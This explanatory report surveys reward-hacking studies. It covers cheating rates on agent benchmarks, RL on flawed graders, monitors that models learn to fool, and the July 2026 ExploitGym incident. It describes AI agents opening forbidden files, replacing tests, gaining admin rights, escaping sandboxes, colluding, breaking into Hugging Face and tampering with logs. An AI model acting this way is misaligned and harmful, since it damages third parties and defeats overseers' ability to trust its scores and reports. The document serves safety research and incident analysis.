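Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three puzzles, including Wordle, for five of the models. Hack rates generally rose with difficulty, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easier tasks. The results are compatible because making a puzzle harder reduces the chance of honest success without making the hidden file harder to open. The coding tasks that Zhong and colleagues used are impossible to solve honestly at any difficulty, so making them harder only makes cheating harder.

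A stronger model can have a lower hack rate because it gets stuck less often, even if it is just as likely to cheat when stuck. Suppose two models each look for a shortcut in half the games where they get stuck. If one gets stuck in 10% of games and the other in 60%, their hack rates will be 5% and 30%.

The length of a run also affects whether it reveals hacking. In series of ten Wordle games, models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, so a three-game run would miss a model that first hacks in the sixth game. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again.

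*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) put the shortcuts in the data that agents used to build statistical models. The agents tried to improve their scores on a public test set. In one task, the same sources appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. In another, the training data contained near-copies of the test examples. The third task had random labels, so an honest agent would report that nothing could be predicted. None of these shortcuts worked on a second test set, which the agents never saw.

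Two language models judged the runs, and on average they classified 57.1% as reward hacking. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked in 9.5% of runs in the games but 69.4% on these data tasks. GPT-5.4's rates were 8.5% and 50.0%. The difference may partly arise because exploiting a pattern in the training data resembles ordinary statistical work, while opening a hidden solution is plainly cheating. A careful analyst would avoid the pattern because it won't hold for new data, but an agent told to raise the public score might consider it fair. This can't fully explain the difference, because Prasad and colleagues found that most agents named the shortcut or questioned their method in the large majority of runs that both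 judges classified as hacking.

### When the score misrepresents the behaviour

A study of small grid-based games shows that scores can easily mislead in either direction. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models text versions of games that researchers had designed in 2017 to test the safety of RL agents. Each game has an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. In a tomato-watering game, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward but 3.41 on the hidden one. This is consistent with the model exploiting a difference between what it sees and the actual state of the game.

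Boat Race is harder to interpret. The agent should complete laps, and it earns observed reward by stepping on arrow squares:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

In an example run, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect reward instead of going around the track. Çağatan and Zhao treat this as an exploit, but it looks at least as much like poor planning, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more of both rewards. Here the more capable model did what the designer wanted because completing laps was also the better way to earn reward.

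A high safety score can also be accidental. In a game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden reward. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off square for an object to collect and walked into it.

The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the aim of the game, so some failures may simply reflect confusion about the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that an unclear task isn't the main cause of the gap between this model and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48.42 without the instruction. But the instruction closed more than half of that gap, so ambiguity seems to account for much of it.

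### CheatBench and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Newer tests give much higher cheating rates for some models and much lower ones for others. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Its ten categories include mathematical research, protein design, drawing and office work. Most tasks create an expectation of honest work and contain a clue that leads to forbidden material. In one, the agent must use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The image's metadata names a file that contains reference coordinates. The agent may notice the name, but opening the file counts as cheating.

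Several tasks combine the two designs by planting a shortcut and making honest success impossible. The photograph checker uses coordinates unrelated to the real location, a jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces, and the protein checker accepts only planted sequences. The agents aren't told this. A low cheating rate on these tasks can't be due to agents succeeding honestly.

In September 2026, Infobae reported cheating rates from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. In the paper's later results, Grok 4.7 has the highest rate, at 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, at 11.2%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* also gives 11% for Opus 5.5. Astra's rate barely changed, at about 47%, so the lowest rate fell mainly because the set of models was different.

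Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, but its rate varied widely by category. The rate was 0% in five categories and 62% in mathematical research, which accounts for more than half of the model's average. Claude Fable 5.1 also varied widely, cheating in 2% of board games and all office-work tasks.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker late in 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reward-hacking rates across 25 scenarios were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One scenario in 25 would be 4%, so to get a rate of 0.8%, Gray Swan must have run scenarios more than once or given partial scores. iAfrica does not report how Gray Swan defined a hack, how difficult the tasks were, or whether the prompts prohibited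 shortcuts, so the rates are hard to interpret except as a comparison between these models.

### Why the figures differ so much

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra are different versions, so their rates of 0.8% and 47% do not show that the two tests give different results for the same model. Three models do appear in both sets of results. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11.2% on *CheatBench* and 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker, Grok 4.7 has 77.9% and 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 75% and 62.8%. Opus 5.5 is far below the other two on both tests, which suggests a real difference in behaviour. Grok 4.7 has a higher rate than Gemini 3.8 Flash on *CheatBench* but a lower one on Gray Swan's tracker.

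Explicit prohibitions could account for a gap of almost any size. Phan and colleagues normally rely on context, such as a job interview, to make it clear that the agent should work honestly. They also tested four models with a short reminder at the end of the prompt:

| Model | Original prompt | Reminder to do its own work | Reminder not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 79.6% | 58.9% |
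| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 16.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 4.2% | 2.8% |

For most of the tasks, the second reminder was two words long. A test that included such a reminder would have made Astra look almost entirely honest. Phan and colleagues leave reminders out of the main test because users rarely list everything they would object to, and because a prohibition signals that someone may be checking. Those are good reasons if the aim is to measure how models behave when nobody has spelled out the rules. The rates with a reminder may be more useful to a company that can write its own instructions.

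The effect of a prohibition also depends on its wording. The instructions for one category of menial calculations already forbade code, yet six of the nine models had a rate of 100% there, including Astra, whose rate fell to 5% with the two-word reminder. By contrast, a rule against several statistical shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points on average. It cut GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with the rule than without it.

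The difficulty of a task can change how an agent interprets its instructions. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test in which the agent could consult a chess engine. The original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do unaided. Phan and colleagues added a sentence explaining that the test measured chess ability against other players. Astra's use of the engine then fell from 90% to 15% of games, and Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero, with 20 games in each condition. An agent told to beat an opponent it cannot beat alone might reasonably infer that it is supposed to use the engine, so the original rates probably overstate the tendency to cheat.

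The definition of cheating varies even within *CheatBench*. Some categories count failed attempts to read forbidden material, and others count only successful ones. In software engineering, a task counts as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt, so extra attempts can raise the rate but never lower it. *ImpossibleBench* counts only cheats that pass the tests.

A model's cheating rate can also depend on the harness. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% in its developer's harness but 96.6% in a general one. The same change moved Astra's average only from 51.7% to 49.2%, and Prasad and colleagues found no significant effect when they moved two models to another harness. Because the effect varies, an evaluator can't apply one correction to every model.

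### Stronger models with lower rates

Phan and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer models from the same companies on matched examples from four tasks. The earlier models found the planted clue less often, which is a difference in capability. They were also less likely to cheat once they had found it. This looks like a difference in propensity, but a weaker model might also fail to recognise how it could use the clue.

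The rise is much larger for Google's models than for OpenAI's. The average of each model's published rates for the four tasks rose from 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only from about 56% for GPT-5 to 61% for GPT-6 Astra. These averages cover all the examples, not only the matched ones. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the cheating rate fell from 95% to 35% in creative-writing tasks and rose from 5% to 70% in protein-design tasks, and a general increase in skill can't explain both changes.

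A newer model can also cheat much less than its predecessor. In Anthropic's own harness, excluding the category that measures flattery, Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 about 11%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost the ability to open a file, so most of the drop probably comes from a lower propensity to cheat. Astra's response to the reminders also suggests a change in propensity, since two extra words can't have removed any of its skills.

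The findings conflict only if capability and propensity must rise together. A more capable model can find and use more openings, which raises k, but its developers may also have trained it not to use them, which lowers w. Studies that find more exploitation in stronger models may be measuring the rise in k, while the lowest rates among recent models suggest that a fall in w can outweigh it. None of these comparisons varies capability alone. The reasoning-effort experiment comes closest, and it found only a weak effect.

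Low cheating rates could also mean that models recognised the trap. In *CheatBench*, however, models cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said or suspected that the task was testing their honesty, compared with 62.3% of the others. This comparison can't establish how suspicion affects cheating, because an agent that explores more is more likely both to notice the bait and to take it. It also misses models that recognise a trap without mentioning it.

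Recognising that an action is wrong doesn't always prevent it. After its protein designs had failed seven checks, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, but it opened the file in its next action.

Evaluators could separate some of these explanations by reporting how often a model succeeds honestly, how often it finds a way to cheat, and how often it cheats once it has found one. Suppose one model finds a planted answer in 90% of runs and uses it in 10% of those, while another finds it in 15% of runs and uses it in 60% of those. Both have a cheating rate of 9%. If a different prompt led both models to use the answer whenever they found it, the first model's rate would rise to 90%, but the second's would reach only 15% unless it also found the answer more often.

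## How training on a flawed grader teaches exploitation

RL on a flawed grader can make a model better at finding exploits and more likely to use them, because the grader rewards an exploit just as it rewards a solution.

### How one rewarded exploit becomes a habit

Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of RL. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the grader scores each one. Training then makes the outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

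Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 16 times. Fifteen attempts fail and score 0, and one scores 1 by exploiting the tests. The average score is 0.0625, so the exploit scores 0.9375 above average and is the only attempt that the update reinforces. If eight of the other attempts had passed honestly, the average would be 0.5625. The exploit would then score only 0.4375 above average, and the update would reinforce each honest solution just as strongly. The update therefore reinforces an exploit most on problems that the model rarely solves.

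If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so training reinforces none of them. Training also can't reinforce an exploit the model never tries, however large the reward would be.

A rare exploit can quickly become common once the model finds it. Suppose a model exploits the grader in 0.09% of attempts and each update multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.1. The rate would be about 1% after 25 updates, 10% after 50 and 50% after 74. Real growth is less regular, but a developer could still see almost no exploits for a long time before they become common.

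Later attempts can also turn up better exploits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on flawed coding tasks. They designed one set of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. GPT-OSS's exploit involved replacing a program that all the tests relied on. It had not become the main exploit by the end of training, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with more time.

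### A small model and a replaceable test

*Steering RL Training*, a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, documents this process in Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. The model had to solve medium and hard programming problems. The harness checked each solution by calling a test function in the same program as the model's code. If the model wrote its own function with the same name, that function replaced the real one. The prompt named the function but didn't mention that it could be replaced.

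The researchers counted a solution as an exploit if it passed the model's own test function but failed the real tests. They also trained a control model on the same problems without the flaw.

Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited or tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of attempts. At 256 attempts per training step, that is roughly one every four steps. Even so, exploits eventually outnumbered correct solutions in every observed run with the flaw, typically after 80 to 100 steps.

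In the evaluation after training, the models exploited the flaw about 79% of the time, compared with about 0% for the control. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. The researchers varied the function's name in this evaluation, so the models had learned more than a single name.

The control shows that the behaviour came from training with the flaw, but some of it may reflect confusion about the prompt's instructions. When the researchers explained in the prompt that the function raises an error if a test fails, the exploit rate fell to about 21%. They ran that version once, so the drop could be partly chance.

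A small model was enough because the exploit took little skill. Qwen3-4B could already write a short function that accepts anything, so training mainly had to make it do so more often. In the earlier formula, this is mostly an increase in w, the chance that a model takes a route it can use.

### When the model does not find the exploit

Other models from the same family learned much more slowly from a more varied set of flaws. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. The problem descriptions contained clues, but some exploits were still hard to work out. The group found that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters barely learned to exploit the graders through RL unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. With that prompt, the models found exploits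 more often, so the graders rewarded more of them.

EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13:

| Model | Exploits found when asked to look | Exploits found when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits but differed greatly in their propensity to use them. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low propensity also explains its slow progress under RL. That is plausible, although the RL experiments used smaller Qwen models. How easy the loophole is to exploit probably matters too. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, one exploit worked on every problem, so each success made the next more likely.

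A few examples seen earlier in training can teach a model an exploit that it would not find through RL alone. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit both the puzzle file and the file that checked the answer. Under RL alone, only two of eight models learned to exploit this access.

The team then took the models that had not learned the exploit and, before repeating the RL, trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. These were all the solutions that had passed the tests, including about 1.2%, fewer than 200, that had passed by cheating. After the RL, Qwen2.5-7B exploited the checker in 96% of its answers, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did.

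Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept Qwen2.5-7B's exploitation near zero throughout RL and led to the highest rate of honest success in the comparison, about 78%. This repair is easy if a developer can check every example, as Khalifa and colleagues could with arithmetic.

Whether a model finds an exploit also depends on the training set-up. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained GPT-OSS models at AISI for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models did not learn to exploit the graders unless the prompt described how, even after training on documents about the exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov, however, arranged their tasks to encourage exploration, and GPT-OSS 120b found exploits in them fairly easily. A developer therefore can't assume that a model won't exploit a flaw because it missed a similar one in another training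 run.

### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

In the experiments above, researchers knew about the flaws and could measure their effects. In August 2026, OpenAI reported flaws it had missed in its own training. It had reviewed the training of the models whose agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. It searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of past runs, and studied millions of attempts.

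In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library. It could send inputs to the original and compare the results, but was not supposed to see the original program. The agent found a weakness in the set-up, obtained the program and copied it into its submission. The grader rewarded the copy, and training reinforced the behaviour.

According to OpenAI, such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was simpler than this example and involved finding answers on public websites or in version history.

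Agents also increasingly probed their environment for ways around its limits, especially when a tool or internet connection was missing or broken. One agent had to give a post on a test website a particular timestamp, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the timestamp and received a positive reward. A grader that checked only the timestamp would have rewarded this too, so a broken task can teach an agent to exceed its permissions even if the scoring is accurate.

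Some models tried to hide their cheating by erasing or altering their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. It found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

The findings about training come from OpenAI's review of itself, although METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, assessed the agents' behaviour in the incident. They are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes them somewhat more credible. A rising rate doesn't prove that rewards for cheating caused the rise, because agents may probe more as they become more capable or persistent. Training a second model on repaired versions of the tasks would test this better.

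### Whether the habit spreads to other misbehaviour

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to exploit graders can change a model's behaviour much more broadly. In the experiment, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to follow safety rules.

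When researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Anthropic had not trained it to do any of this. Further training on human feedback improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

Attempts to reproduce these results have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with incorrect tests. Misbehaviour rose only in the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests. AISI's replication with open models produced consistent exploitation but inconsistent misbehaviour elsewhere. In 65% of trials, one small Olmo model framed a colleague for breaking the rules, but it misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of cases on each of three other tests. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour in either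 of their models, although both had become frequent exploiters.

The studies may disagree partly because only some of the models were told about the exploits beforehand. Yudelson and Ivanov left their models to discover the exploits, whereas Anthropic and AISI described them in prompts or training documents. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents could lead a model to treat reward hacking as one trait and associate it with malice. Nobody has isolated this factor, and the studies also used different models and tasks. Training on a flawed grader can cause wider misbehaviour, but the replications suggest that this is far from certain.

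### Forbidding the exploit or allowing it

The simplest response to a known exploit is to forbid it in the training prompt. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* with four open models whose prompts also described the exploits. The prohibitions delayed and reduced exploitation but did not prevent it. The grader still rewarded the exploits, so training reinforced the behavior that the prompt prohibited.

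In inoculation prompting, the developer uses a training prompt that allows the exploit, or even asks for it, and removes this instruction after training. If a prompt forbids cheating but the grader rewards it, training may teach the model to disregard instructions in general. Permitting the exploit lets the model earn the same reward without disobeying. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as confining the triggers for the bad behaviour to conditions outside normal use.

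In Anthropic's experiment, prompts that encouraged the exploit greatly reduced wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings increased it. Anthropic says it uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, when training Claude, as a precaution against exploits it hasn't detected. The technique also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose inoculated models learned the exploit but misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned it. According to Jose and Stastny, AISI's replication found no measurable benefit. The danger of strict warnings is also uncertain, since Yudelson and Ivanov saw no increase in wider misbehaviour with extremely forceful ones.

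Inoculation is less reliable at preventing the exploit itself than at preventing wider misbehaviour. With Qwen3-4B, some runs had low exploit rates after the researchers removed the instruction, but in others the model had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most. Khalifa and colleagues nearly eliminated exploitation once they withdrew the instruction, but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.

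Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could learn the permission before RL instead of reading it in every prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. After RL on the flawed tests, however, it misbehaved more than models that had not seen the documents, so its statements about reward hacking were a poor guide to how later training would change it. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

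### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

Developers can also use a monitor to flag exploits during training, then either subtract a penalty from a flagged attempt's reward or discard the attempt so that it doesn't affect the update. The monitor could be a fixed program, another language model acting as a judge, or a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity).

When the monitor in the Qwen3-4B experiment always identified exploits correctly, penalties kept exploitation at about 0% and discarding kept it to 0.9%. Both models also became better at coding than the control trained without the flaw, a result the researchers could not fully explain.

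Discarding was slightly weaker because correct solutions that also replaced the test function did not count as exploits. They kept earning rewards, so the model learned to replace the function more often. Discarding can also fail badly with a poor monitor, because if the monitor removes most of a batch, a few missed exploits can dominate the update.

How accurate a monitor has to be depends on the rewards. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gave 3.5 points for a passing solution and 0.5 for valid code that failed. Suppose a flagged attempt loses 3 points and the monitor is right 90% of the time. An exploit then earns 0.8 points on average, less than the 1.25 or so that an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns after false alarms. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, the exploit earns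 more, with an average of 1.4 points compared to 0.65 for the honest attempt.

### Learning to satisfy the monitor

This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random, but a monitor tends to miss particular kinds of exploit, and training can steer a model towards them. An exploit that the monitor misses earns the full reward, so the same training that taught the model to exploit the grader can also teach it to exploit the monitor.

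Wong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on a similar coding task, using ten runs per condition. When they penalised the model with an ordinary probe or judge, most runs still ended in exploitation. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were less accurate at the start. Accuracy before training was therefore a poor predictor of how well a monitor would prevent exploitation.

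When a judge monitored the runs, the model increasingly surrounded its exploits with reassuring text. An explanation followed the code in 29% of exploits, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. In three of the monitored runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. On the same runs, the accuracy of three other language models that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second judge may therefore miss the same exploits as the first.

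Probes failed in two stages. The model first settled on exploits that the probe already tended to miss. Later, changes in the model's internal activity lowered the probe's scores. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them prevented these changes, but in some runs the model still exploited errors the probe had made from the start.

These results seem to conflict with *Steering RL Training*, where a penalty based on a probe kept exploitation at zero. But that paper trained its probe on the same kind of coding problem used in the RL task, and tested it in only three runs of 200 steps. Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other data and ran the coding task for 400 steps. When they instead trained a probe on the task itself, it suppressed exploitation. The model's internal activity still shifted in new runs, though, so the low exploit rate did not mean the model had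 stopped adapting to the probe.

Weak penalties barely reduced exploitation. Stronger ones suppressed it, but they also encouraged the model to evade the monitor, because the monitor's verdict became a larger part of the reward. At the strongest probe setting, 40% of runs deteriorated until the model gave only wrong answers. OpenAI plans to use more reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during RL, so it will face the same trade-off.

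Using easier problems reduced exploitation without putting more pressure on the monitor. With no monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in exploitation, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where exploitation also began about 70 steps later. This fits the earlier GRPO example, in which honest successes reduced the exploit's advantage over the average.

Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors, and used a more capable judge where the monitor was a judge. They tested this on two further tasks, one where the grader rewarded agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis and one where it rewarded biographies full of invented facts. The improved judge reduced agreement with the mistaken diagnosis to the level of a model trained without the flaw and fully suppressed the invention of facts, but the improved probe reduced invention only slightly. These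 results all come from one small model that produced no written reasoning, and a larger model might find subtler ways to satisfy a monitor.

A fixed check, such as a file comparison, leaves less room for persuasion than a judge does because the model's explanation cannot change the result. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic task, every exploit required a forbidden change to one of the two files, so a simple file comparison can identify it. Penalties in that task cut exploitation to below 20% while honest performance continued to improve. But a file comparison would miss an exploit that passes weak tests by returning a hard-coded 183,600 for "2d3h", because that code is in the file the model is supposed to edit.

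## The July 2026 ExploitGym incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. They gained far more access than OpenAI had given them, and they used much of it to look for ways to pass tasks they could not solve. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it produced with Redwood Research.

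### What ExploitGym measures

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a flaw in a program into an attack. A flaw alone may, for example, let someone crash the program without giving them any control over it. Each task gives the agent the code of a real program, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must use the flaw to run its own code with privileges it should not have. The programs include media software, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers and the Linux kernel. To prove that the attack worked, the agent submits a flag, a secret string that it could not otherwise read.

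In the published design, an agent must produce a correct flag to pass a task, and a second agent must judge from the transcript that the attack used the given vulnerability. The second agent checks this because the first might have found an easier vulnerability or copied a public attack. With a limit of two hours per task, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, passed 157 tasks.

Some tasks have no solution, because not every real flaw can give an attacker control. According to the blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the benchmark's designers estimate that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the usual security defences switched off. The share would probably be much lower with the defences on.

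The post also quotes the designers' prompt, which disqualifies an attack that triggers the given flaw but succeeds by unrelated means. OpenAI could have changed that wording, but METR confirms that OpenAI's instructions made the same restriction clear. The agents therefore did not have permission to hack whatever they could reach.

### The intended isolation and the sequence of events

OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox without direct internet access, and the agents were not supposed to contact one another. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal package server. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

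The agents found a way to exchange messages through the shared server. They later broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown software flaws and login details that other people had exposed online.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have gained administrator access to the package server and takes it offline |
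| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start exchanging messages |
| 10 July | Agents find working login details for Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
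| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and stops ExploitGym |

According to METR, about 1,200 agents took part in the message exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if the total was at least 20,000, at most about 6% took part in the exchange. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the exchange for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest.

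Isolation can also fail without reward hacking. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations' systems. If a faulty set-up presents a real machine as the target, a model that attacks it may be doing the task it was given. The ExploitGym case differs because the agents looked for ways around the task.

### How the investigators worked

OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

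Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out. OpenAI and Hugging Face had their own records, so the dates and main events don't depend on this analysis alone, but counts of what agents intended are much less reliable.

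The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions. METR found false outputs in at least 96 transcripts, all of which appeared to be small tests. OpenAI stated that no tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two accounts are compatible if METR received a different record from those logs.

OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the message exchange or the attack. The transcripts are good evidence of what participants did, but they can't show how participants differed from the many agents that never joined.

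### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved.

The agent that started the main exchange had one of these problems. METR reports that the agent worked for hours before concluding that its flaw was useless, because the program discarded the data the flaw affected. The agent then posted a message asking other agents for ideas. OpenAI describes a similar case from training in May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking others to upload it.

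Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, yet the designers' estimate implies that about 270 to 360 tasks are impossible. The designers may have been too pessimistic, or OpenAI may have counted some flags that agents obtained by other means, since according to METR, OpenAI did not use the second agent that checks transcripts.

OpenAI also found that agents could be more likely to take part in the exchange and the attack on harder tasks and with more reasoning. Some agents had reasoning budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's public products. More reasoning may not have made them more willing to cheat, since agents that run for longer also have more time to discover the exchange. If an agent has a 1% chance of discovering it in each hour of work, it has about a 2% chance over two hours and a 38% chance over 48 hours. Agents with impossible tasks would also tend to run for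 longer, because they can't finish by solving the task.

Neither investigation included a controlled comparison that could separate these effects. Investigators could do this by giving the same model the same budget on solvable and impossible tasks, with and without access to other agents. The case for impossible tasks as a trigger is still strong, because agents often gave impossibility as their reason for looking elsewhere, and the accidentally impossible task at AISI had led to similar behaviour.

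Removing such tasks in advance would be difficult because it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw allows an attack. An evaluator could instead let agents report a task as impossible and end the run. A similar option greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 in *ImpossibleBench*. However, those agents could see the contradiction in their tests, while an ExploitGym agent may never be sure that no attack exists.

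### The check that OpenAI did not run

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents needed only four hours to develop a way to cheat by producing the correct flag for any task. METR believes OpenAI's grader would have accepted these flags.

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second agent that reads transcripts. They concluded that the grader would reject a flag if the transcript did not contain a legitimate attack. They considered an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag, because they expected the grader to search for the first place where the flag appeared. Their inference was wrong, though reasonable given the paper and their instructions.

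Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. They looked for ways to make a false success look real and to learn how the grader worked. Some ended their own runs early, accepting that they would probably fail, so that others could learn what happened when an agent submitted its work.

A model can therefore optimise against an imagined grader as well as a real one. In the earlier formula, e measures the routes to the score that are actually open, and here one was open on every task. An evaluator who examined only OpenAI's grading code would have predicted that agents would submit the false flags. The evaluator would also have needed to know what the agents had read about the benchmark to predict what they did instead.

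The agents imagined a grader and worried about the actions in their transcripts, but they showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read both. METR suggests that the agents may have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning itself, but METR is not sure.

The agents would have had the same reason to attack if OpenAI had used the second agent and the belief had been true, so the incident shouldn't be blamed on the belief being false. The check might have protected the scores, but it probably wouldn't have protected Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told the agents that only the flag counted, many might have submitted false flags and stopped, which would have spared Hugging Face but made the scores worthless.

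The number of false passes the agents earned is unknown. METR did not examine their submissions closely, and many runs seem to have ended before the agents could submit anything.

### Answers or information about the grader

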